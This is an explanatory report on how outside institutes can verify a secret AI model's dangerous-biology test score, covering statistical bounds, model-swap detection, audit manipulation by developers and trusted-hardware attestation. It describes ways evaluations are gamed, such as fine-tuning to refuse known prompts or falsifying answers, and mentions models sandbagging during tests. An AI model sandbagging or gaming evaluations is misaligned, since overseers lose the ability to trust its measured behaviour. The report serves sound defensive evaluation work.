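# Verifying a Secret AI Model Through Prompts and Trusted Hardware

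## Testing a model that must stay secret

Developers of large AI models often let outside testers check the models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. Several of these testers are government bodies, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The tester writes questions, puts them to the model and scores the answers. The developer will not reveal the model's inner workings, and the tester does not want the developer to see the questions. Verification here means giving people more reason to believe the score than either side's word.

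Suppose an institute has written 1,000 private prompts, each asking for help with dangerous biology. Its scoring code marks each answer as useful help or not. A model that gives useful help on 40 of the prompts scores 4%, and a lower score is better. The prompts and the scoring code together make up the task set. This example is invented, but real tests are similar. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists chemical and biological misuse among its test areas and describes question sets that a second AI model grades using experts' marking guides.

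### Weights, code and three cryptographic tools

The developer keeps both the model's weights and its inference code secret. Weights are the numbers that training produces, up to trillions in the largest models, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Inference code is the software that uses the weights to turn a prompt into an answer. The same weights can behave differently under different inference code, for instance with a different randomness setting, so a test result applies only to the weights and code that were tested together.

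A hash, one of three standard tools for proving something about secret files, is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash, and for a well-designed hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights without revealing them, and an auditor who is later allowed to hash a file can tell whether it is the same one. The hash alone does not show that this file produced a given set of answers.

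Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects a prompt while it is being sent over the internet or stored on a disk. But an ordinary computer has to unscramble the prompt before the model can process it, and whoever runs the computer can then read it.

A digital signature uses two keys, one the signer keeps private and one the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a given file and that nobody has altered it since. This proves who vouched for a statement, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. For example, a developer could sign "model A answered these prompts" when model B actually answered them.

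### Sending the prompts, or handing over the weights

The easy way to run the 1,000 prompts is to send them through the developer's ordinary interface, which connects to the developer's own servers. Testers call this black-box access, meaning they can only send prompts and read answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get only this. The drawback for the institute is that the prompts arrive in readable form on the developer's machines.

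How long a company keeps prompts and outputs depends on the company and the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for its most capable models, in force since June 9, 2026, on the grounds that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags it, approved reviewers can read it and the company may keep it longer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible business customers a temporary exemption. By contrast, OpenAI promises eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system under test that would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal instead of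 the text.

These terms are for customers, and an institute may negotiate better ones. Even so, its 1,000 requests for help with dangerous biology would look very much like the misuse that monitors are meant to flag.

Evaluators have mostly tried to keep their test questions private by asking for promises. The AI Security Institute wants "non-logging guarantees" from developers. The rules of *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computer screens, forbid running its private questions on any service whose operator will not promise to discard them and keep them out of training. But nobody outside the company can confirm that a server kept no copy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, doubted that an evaluator could verify a zero-retention policy, and could not tell whether developers applied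 such policies to outside evaluations at all. They cite the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, who wrote a separate "semi-private" set of questions for commercial models because they would not expose the fully private set to a company's servers.

Promises may have worked. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that contracts and zero-logging arrangements have long kept outside test prompts confidential. But an institute relying on a promise could not tell if it had been broken, which is enough to justify a stronger safeguard even without a known breach.

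The other option is for the institute to take a copy of the weights and run the test on its own computers. That protects the prompts completely but puts the developer's main asset at risk. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model in the tens of millions of dollars, and governments also worry about theft for national security reasons. In *Double Blind Evals*, a paper from Google, the privacy software group OpenMined and several evaluators, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark private.

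Partial access carries the same risk on a smaller scale. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can let an outsider work out details of its design, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, has published a report on the security of evaluators' access. In Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the report's co-author Louise Marie Hurel describes "poorly mapped" risks ranging from leaked intellectual property to exploitation by state-backed hackers. Developers therefore have security reasons to refuse to hand over weights.

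### What a leaked test does to a score

The importance of keeping test questions secret depends on how much a leak would distort the results. When test questions get into a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. They have measured its effects mainly in mathematics.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for contamination in 31 open models. They reworded the problems in two well-known mathematics benchmarks and measured how much better each model predicted the original wording than the new wording. A large gap suggests that the original was in the model's training data. About half the models showed signs of this. *Double Blind Evals* cites the result as strong evidence of leakage, which slightly overstates it, because most of the signal came from questions that the benchmarks' makers publish for training. Developers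 are allowed to train on those questions, though comparisons become unfair if they don't disclose it. The signs that test questions had leaked were less consistent. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, could complete every sampled five-token sequence in 223 training problems from one benchmark and 67 from the other, and in 25 test problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each had seen. They mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test into the training text. With up to ten copies, scores stayed close to those of clean models. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gain came entirely from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems or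 changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones.

On its own, this result is mildly reassuring about a single accidental leak, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the biggest commercial systems. The test copies were also added during the first, broad stage of training, where they make up a tiny share of the text. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, needs far fewer copies to raise scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-weight model averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks when fine-tuned on clean examples, and 53.3% when the mix included three copies of the benchmarks.

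In the biology example, a leak would lower the score, because the developer wants a low one. A developer who had the 1,000 prompts could fine-tune the model to refuse them. If refusals behave like the memorised mathematics, the model would refuse the institute's exact wordings but still help anyone who phrased the request differently. The score would then be reassuring even though the risk was unchanged, which is the outcome an institute has most reason to fear. This prediction is an extrapolation, since these experiments measured correct answers and not refusals.

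Biology prompts also need protecting because a good set of dangerous questions can show an attacker which steps matter. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the scoring method needs protecting too, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cars had software that detected the official test from steering position, speed and running time, and changed how the emission controls worked whenever the car was not being tested. The company could write that software because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

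A developer can game a test without seeing its secret prompts, by trying many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous models' answers. They found that Meta had tried 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models, under a policy that let favoured companies publish only their best result. Suppose 27 variants each have a 4% chance of helping on any of the institute's prompts. The lowest score among them would be about 2.8% by luck alone. The researchers also measured how much access to test data can help. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

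There are two reasonable objections to keeping the test secret. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of a test they never see, and secrecy limits how much developers, who know their own models best, can help. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept both objections but answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that a developer can tell the evaluator more about the model without seeing the test. That seems right for the biology prompts, because the institute needs to know how to switch off the safety filters and which settings bring out the model's full ability, and a developer can explain both without reading the prompts.

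### Separating the proof from the secret

Bucknall and colleagues state the conflict formally. Let $P_M$ be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap ($P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$). The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information, $P_E$, also overlaps with what the owner needs, $R_M$ ($P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$).

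The authors count assurances as information, such as confidence that the other side is keeping to the agreed limits. In the biology example, the developer needs to know that the institute is not using the session to copy the model, but it doesn't need the prompts themselves. The institute can do without the weights if it can be sure which model answered. If someone can supply these assurances without revealing the secrets behind them, most of the overlap disappears.

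An older line of work treats this as a general problem about information. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use "structured transparency" for any arrangement that enforces agreed rules about who learns what, when, and what they may do with it. They break it into five parts and illustrate them with a letter:

- Input privacy is the envelope. The carrier handles the contents without reading them, as a computer might process the prompts and weights without exposing either.
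- Output privacy means leaving out of the letter anything the reader should not be able to infer. A published 4% gives away little about any one prompt, while a list of all 1,000 answers would give away a lot.
- Input verification is the signature, which shows where the contents came from.
- Output verification is the wax seal, evidence that nobody has tampered with the letter. In a test it would show that the computation ran as agreed.
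- Flow governance is a safe that only the recipient can open. It settles who can change the rules, for example who could authorise a second run.

The 2020 paper also explains why the older methods fail. Once a developer has a copy of the prompts, no technical barrier limits what it does with them, which the authors call the copy problem. Proving one fact often means revealing others, as when someone shows a whole driving licence to prove their age. A neutral third party could hold both secrets and run the test, but someone would then have to oversee that party.

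The newer proposal replaces the third party with a machine. Both sides load their secrets into an enclave, a sealed and encrypted part of a computer that the computer's operator cannot read. The chip signs a statement of which software ran. Institutes and developers tried versions of this in 2024 and 2026.

### Five questions about one score

Suppose the institute announces that the model scored 4%. A reader deciding how much weight to give that score has five questions to ask, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

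1. Which model answered? The developer might have sent the prompts to a more cautious variant, or picked the best of 27.
2. Did the tasks run as written? Someone could have dropped prompts, cut answers short, altered the scoring code or put an extra filter in front of the model.
3. Who saw what? The developer may have read the prompts, the institute may have learned something about the weights, and the company that owns the computers may have seen both.
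4. Does the public get the same model? Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a version on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard matched the one a company sold. Bucknall and colleagues explain the temptation: the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that customers like best.
5. Does the score measure the property? The 4% is a fact about 1,000 prompts. It says something about dangerous help in general only if the prompts resemble what a real attacker would ask, the scoring code can tell useful help from confident nonsense, and the model was not performing below its real ability during the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

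## What prompts alone can establish

An institute with black-box access and no special hardware can only send prompts and analyze the answers statistically. This lets it put an upper bound on how often the model fails on similar prompts, as long as the developer lets the model answer normally. It can learn much less about which model answered.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the model in the biology example gives useful help on none of the 1,000 prompts. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because rare failures might not have turned up. If the model fails on a fraction $p$ of such prompts, and the prompts are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

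$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 prompts this gives 0.299%, or about one in 334. Statisticians call the $3/n$ shortcut the rule of three.

Even a 0.3% failure rate can mean many failures for a popular AI service, because it answers a huge number of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of prompts times the failure rate. A service that answered a billion prompts like the tested ones could therefore fail about 3 million times without contradicting the clean result. Most real prompts have nothing to do with dangerous biology. If one in 10,000 does, the billion includes 100,000 such requests, and the bound allows about 300 failures, which is still a lot when a failure means helping with a biological weapon.

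Running more prompts lowers the bound, but slowly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that an evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and about 300,000 to rule out one in 100,000. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites engineering work from 1993 showing that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes very many trials.

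The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variants of one idea. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 40 ideas with 25 wordings each, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (25-1) \times 0.1 = 3.4$, which leaves the equivalent of 294 independent prompts. The bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

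Asking each prompt only once can also miss harmful answers, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A model can refuse a request nine times and help on the tenth. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove this randomness. With only a few samples per prompt, the estimated failure rate was close to zero. If a prompt gets useful help 5% of the time, a single test will probably miss it, but an attacker who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of success. An institute that cares about persistent attackers should therefore sample each prompt many times and report results per prompt as well as per answer.

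### Why the bound covers only similar prompts

The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the tested ones. If all 1,000 prompts are direct questions in English, a clean result puts no limit on how often the model helps someone who writes in another language or disguises the request as fiction. Kaur makes the formal point that a model could fail on almost every prompt in a region the test hardly touches and still produce a clean result.

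Current data make it hard to show that a set of test prompts resembles real attacks. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based similarity scale, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. But attack prompts should look different from these queries, which came from ordinary users. A useful comparison would need real attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of them.

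Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign, in which experts adapt their prompts to the model's answers, succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against the model under test, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that an evaluator trying to tell a failure rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get equally strong evidence. The percentages are illustrative, though, and to measure the 90% an institute would need a model that it already knows to be dangerous. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts send. For rare and severe harms, a campaign still looks like a better use of an institute's time than writing thousands more fixed prompts.

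### Testing which model answered

All of this assumes that the answers came from the model the developer named. Researchers have built tests to check this, mainly for customers who suspect that a company is charging for an expensive model and running a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a two-sample test, a standard way of asking whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the suspect service, and collects several answers from each. The test then measures how alike the answers are within each set and between the two sets. If $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the service, and $k$ scores the similarity of two answers, the distance is:

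$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two models' sets of answers. If the models are the same, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. The best similarity score tested simply counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). To decide whether a distance is too large to be chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

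In simulations, a test using 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers each, detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median power (the chance of catching a real change) of 77.4%. It could also detect a short round of fine-tuning. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. This doesn't prove cheating, since a company may compress a model or change its settings for ordinary reasons.

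The test is much less effective against a company trying to hide a swap. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When the compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about half the time when telling compressed models from originals, which is no better than guessing. Checks based on well-known benchmarks fail if the company recognises the questions and sends only those to the real model.

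Tests published since then are better at catching partial swaps. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for honest companies running the same model with different settings, which changes the answers. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how improbable each of the service's answers is under that model. Different settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the auditor corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that are still very unusual. With 200 requests, the method caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. A version of the 2024 test, recalibrated to allow for the same honest variation, caught none of the 10% swaps in the main comparison. However, even with 400 requests, API-TAIL missed a 10% swap to one substitute, an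 older release of the same model, when that substitute came from the developer's own platform with default settings.

### The missing reference copy

Each of these tests compares the service with something the auditor already trusts. For API-TAIL, that is a copy of the weights. Gao and colleagues could use the Llama weights because Meta had published them. An institute testing a secret model has no such copy. If the developer supplied sample answers for comparison, the institute would have to trust the developer that they came from the right model.

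Some newer tests don't need the model's weights because they use the developer's official service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the official service by asking questions near the edge of what the model knows, and puts the cost of auditing a reseller of GPT-6 Astra at about $0.67. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also relies on reference endpoints for the claimed models. This approach works well for a customer who trusts OpenAI and doubts the reseller, but it doesn't help an institute that doubts the developer, because the developer also runs the reference service.

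The institute can still check whether a service has changed over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that looks for prompts where a tiny change in the model causes a large change in its answers, then repeats those prompts over time. The test doesn't need the model's weights and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best black-box method. The institute could use a test like this to detect that the model had changed between Monday's session and Friday's. But if the developer supplied the wrong model on Monday and kept it running, the institute would see no change.

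Even honest providers change their systems often, so a detected change can be hard to interpret. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a label that OpenAI attached to answers to identify the system configuration behind them. They sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names over two months. The answers from each name carried between 37 and 223 different labels, and no label accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. This was true even of dated versions, which developers and researchers treat as fixed. The label also depends on hardware and software, so a new label doesn't necessarily mean new weights. Still, the variation shows that a model's name is a poor guide to the exact system an institute tested.

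### When the developer recognises the tester

A developer usually knows when a test is under way, so it can treat the institute's prompts differently from everyone else's. Meta reportedly did something similar with online adverts. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to find scam adverts. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that came up, so the regulators saw fewer scam adverts than the public did.

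Researchers have studied this problem mostly for fairness audits, in which a regulator checks whether a yes-or-no system, such as one that approves loans, treats two groups equally. Falsifying very few answers can hide unequal treatment. Suppose the regulator sends 400 cases, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two changed answers can hide a gap of one point. In the biology example, a developer could cut the score from 4% to 1% by replacing 30 of the 1,000 answers.

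*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only one source of answers cannot detect a dishonest company, however many questions it asks. If some set of answers would pass the audit, the company can return that set, and the auditor sees exactly what an honest company with a good system would have sent. The institute's 0.3% bound therefore applies only to whatever is behind the test interface and provides no information about the model the public uses.

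*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) shows that an auditor cannot rely on false answers looking wrong if the company knows what the auditor expects, because the company can choose answers that both pass the audit and look plausible. Private reference data restores some ability to detect manipulation, but each prompt the auditor sends reveals some of that data to the company.

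A company can also answer honestly during the audit and change the model later. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assumed that the new model must give the same answers to the audited questions, because the auditor could ask them again. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random. Their proof covers only yes-or-no classifiers, but extrapolating it to large language models is reasonable because those models are very flexible.

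Results suggesting that a model is dangerous are more trustworthy than results suggesting that it is safe. A developer that wants its model to look safe has no reason to fake dangerous answers, so if the model gives useful help with a weapon, the institute can be fairly sure that the developer has a system capable of giving that help.

### Ways to make special treatment harder

The most direct reply is to get answers from a second source. In their 2023 paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the official test interface with the service that ordinary users see, using anonymous access so that the company can't recognise the auditor. They simulated a company that disguised a biased income-prediction system. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries as cross-checks caught the manipulation 70% of the time, even though it could match the two sources only imperfectly. The auditor has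 to work out for itself how much the two sources would differ if the company were honest, because a company that supplied this figure could set it high enough to explain away the manipulation.

Sending the biology prompts from anonymous accounts can't provide a comparison for an unreleased model, because it has no public version. The company's misuse monitors might also block those accounts or trigger more cautious answers than other users get.

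Mixing test prompts into normal traffic makes the tester harder to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend this, along with using varied accounts and locations. They also suggest dividing the test questions into a public set and a private set that changes over time. If the model looks unchanged on the public questions but different on the private ones, the company may have adapted to the public set. Mixed traffic hides who is asking, but it doesn't stop a filter that reacts to the subject of a prompt.

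Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues hide which answers count. The company answers a large set of questions, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to read a small random sample without revealing which ones it chose. A dishonest company then has to change many more answers to be confident of passing. The auditor can catch it by including some questions whose true answers it already knows. If the company changes $m$ of $n$ answers and cannot recognise the $k$ known questions, the chance of catching at least one change is:

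$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

If two of 400 answers had been changed, an ordinary audit using 50 known questions would catch the company only 22% of the time. In the researchers' experiments, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but that chance stayed very low in the most unbalanced dataset. The method fits the institute's problem badly because the developer would have to read every candidate prompt, which would reveal the task set, and could refuse all of them.

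Repeated sampling helps when the special treatment is random or partial. If the developer sends one prompt in ten to a different model, asking the same prompts many times gives the institute more chances to see the difference. But if the developer recognises the institute and changes every answer, repetition only reproduces the same false result. The same happens if the model itself sandbags, which no check on the developer's honesty would reveal.

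Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that behavioural tests are useful for noticing accidental changes, but that a regulator needs proof from inside a company's computers if the company has a reason to hide a change. Cai and colleagues found no software test that works reliably against a determined company, and saw the most promise in trusted hardware. Unlike anonymous prompts, hardware proof needs the developer's cooperation.

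## How trusted hardware proves which software ran

An enclave lets an institute check which software is running on someone else's computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so the computer's owner can't read it, and signs a report of the software it loaded. The institute checks this report before sending any prompts.

Early enclaves had little memory and ran only specially written programs. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system and can run ordinary software. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe the AMD design from the hardware up in *AMD SEV-SNP* and say its competitors differ mostly in naming and firmware details.

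### From power-on to measurement

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which no software is supposed to be able to read. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers and the version of its firmware (the lowest-level software). The key changes with every firmware update, so outsiders can tell which version signed a report and reject versions with known flaws.

When someone starts an enclave, the chip also generates a key for that enclave's memory, which lasts only until the enclave stops. The processor encrypts data when sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. The hypervisor, the program a cloud company uses to run virtual machines, can normally read all their memory, but it can read only encrypted data from the enclave. If the hypervisor swaps in old data or moves data to a different address, the hardware detects the change. The cloud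 company can still shut the enclave down at any time, so the institute has no guarantee that its test will finish.

Encryption would not keep prompts private from the developer if the enclave ran a program that sent them to the developer. The hardware therefore keeps a record, called a measurement, of the software it loads.

A computer starts up in layers. Firmware prepares the machine and loads the operating system, which then loads the application. Each layer hashes the next one before running it and adds that hash to a running record:

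$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

Here $R$ is the record, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the record, but it can't delete an entry or set the record to a value of its choice.

In a simplified example, every hash is a two-digit number. Each update to the record puts the old record and the new component's hash side by side and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The institute has worked out the expected record for firmware with hash 12, an operating system with hash 45 and an evaluation program with hash 78. Someone then changes one file in the operating system to let an administrator log in remotely, which changes its hash to 23.

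| Layer | Expected record | Record after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| Operating system | 1245 → 81 | 1223 → 59 |
| Evaluation program | 8178 → 30 | 5978 → 61 |

The evaluation program is the same in both columns, but the final record is 61 instead of 30, so the institute refuses to send its prompts. Loading the evaluation program before the original operating system would also change the record, to 96. This example has only 97 possible values, so a changed file would sometimes match by chance. AMD uses a hash function called SHA-384, which has about $4 \times 10^{115}$ possible values.

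AMD's chip applies a rule like this to each block of memory it loads at launch, and includes the block's address and permissions. The result covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the startup settings. It doesn't cover files that the operating system later reads from disk or code that it downloads, so the measured software has to check those before using them. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, does this. The measured startup settings fix the contents of a configuration file, and a small measured program enforces the file's settings before anything else runs.

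Anything left out of the measurement is a weak point. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this problem. Settings such as feature flags can change what a program does without changing the program. In the biology example, a developer could use an unmeasured setting to switch on an extra safety filter. The score would fall below 4%, but the measurement would stay the same.

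### Checking the report

The signed report is about a kilobyte long. It contains the measurement, the firmware versions, flags such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the enclave can fill as it likes. Attestation is the process of producing this report and having an outsider check it. For the institute, it could go like this:

1. The institute sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
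2. The enclave generates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and puts the result in the 64-byte field.
3. The chip signs the report.
4. The institute checks that the signature came from a real chip. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and that key signs a certificate for the individual chip. AMD also publishes a list of certificates it has revoked.
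5. The institute compares the measurement with the one it expected, confirms that debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough, and recalculates the hash of the nonce and the public key.
6. If everything matches, the institute encrypts its prompts so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read them.

Without the nonce, a developer could replay an old report from when the machine was running the agreed software. If the report weren't linked to the encryption key, a developer could also forward a real report from a proper enclave, attach its own public key and read the incoming prompts.

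A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip produced the report, so the institute still has to decide which reports to accept. Asad and colleagues advise setting a minimum firmware version. But the client software in *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for running language models in enclaves, accepts machines whose status is "OutOfDate". That may be reasonable for a prototype, but an institute with a secret set of weapons prompts should be stricter, particularly since researchers have extracted signing secrets from an older generation of AMD chips by exploiting firmware flaws.

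### Why the measurement needs a reproducible build

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the enclave's guarantees to hold. Trask and colleagues include the firmware, the core of the operating system, the startup software, the software that manages packaged applications, and the application itself. The chip also belongs on the list. A flaw in any of these could expose the prompts or the weights, so designers remove whatever the enclave doesn't need. *OpenPcc*'s enclave, for example, has no remote login, command shell or privileged account.

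A measurement identifies this software but does not show what it does. Suppose the developer gives the institute a finished program and says its correct measurement is 30, and the enclave then reports 30. The institute knows the machine loaded the developer's program, but the program could still be copying the prompts.

Publishing the source code helps only if the institute can connect that code to the measurement. A build process turns source code into the files that the machine loads, and two builds of the same code often differ slightly. One may contain a different timestamp or use a newer version of a software library, and any such difference changes the hash.

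A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same files. The institute can then read the code, build it, calculate the measurement and compare it with the enclave's report. It can also leave the rebuilding to someone it trusts. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch. Somebody competent still has to read the code, because building a program reproducibly does not stop it from leaking information.

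Three weaker substitutes replace a check that anyone can repeat with a judgment that the institute has to trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) suggests using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or using a program that an independent party has built and checked. Gloria Z mentions having a trusted build service sign a statement of what it built.

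Full reproducibility is still uncommon. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes the software images that run in its private AI service, but outsiders can't rebuild them from source. *OpenPcc* also found that Google and Anthropic had published neither programs nor source code for their designs. Reproducible builds are one of the three mechanisms that Trask and colleagues' method depends on, but they acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce individual builds of the Google operating system they used, because the build process takes private signing keys as inputs. They also relied on Google's service to sign and verify the attestation report. This is a significant gap, as they acknowledge, because the model under test was also Google's.

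### Anthropic's design for secret weights

The design that Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025 leaves the model out of the enclave's software, which makes it easier to keep the model secret while letting others read and rebuild that software. The enclave starts with only a generic loader, a program that can run many different models. The loader must not contain secrets, because anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it, so all parties can inspect it.

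The model's weights and the description of its architecture are encrypted and kept in ordinary storage. A separate key management system holds the decryption key. Once the loader is running, it sends this system an attestation report containing a temporary public key. The system checks the report, encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it to the loader. The loader then decrypts the model inside the enclave. Users can check the same kind of report before they send prompts.

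Where the key is kept affects how safe the weights are. A cloud company's key service is most convenient, but an attacker who took over the developer's cloud account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. A key system on the developer's own machine avoids that risk but requires an outside network connection and some difficult engineering. The key can also stay inside the enclave permanently. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that security guidance from RAND, a research organisation, effectively requires this for models that the most capable states might try to steal.

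With a generic loader, an institute could cover many tests with one careful audit. But the launch measurement is the same whichever model the developer loads, so it would show only that the agreed loader ran, not that it received the right weights. To prove the weights were right, the loader would also have to hash them and include the result in a signed report. The paper describes a design, not a working service.

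### Adding graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. The main processor normally blocks other devices, including the GPU, from reading an enclave's memory. The enclave therefore has to check the GPU before sharing anything with it.

In 2023, NVIDIA described the procedure for its H100, the first GPU to support this. The GPU clears its memory, sets up a hardware firewall and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Like the main processor, it has a private key in its circuits. Software inside the enclave opens an encrypted session with the GPU, collects a signed report of the GPU's measurements, and checks the GPU's certificate against NVIDIA's records. Programs can use the GPU only after these steps.

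*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways for the two chips to exchange data. In the older method, the sender encrypts the data and leaves it in a shared area of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer, and the receiver copies and decrypts it. Other software on the machine can see the buffer but can't read its contents. The newer method brings the GPU inside the enclave's boundary and encrypts the link between the chips, which removes the extra copying. Both chips and any switch between them must support it.

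Data in the H100's own memory is not encrypted. NVIDIA considers that memory safe from everyday physical attack tools because it is in the same package as the processor. *OpenPcc* describes GPU memory as encrypted in this mode, but NVIDIA is the better authority because it makes the chip.

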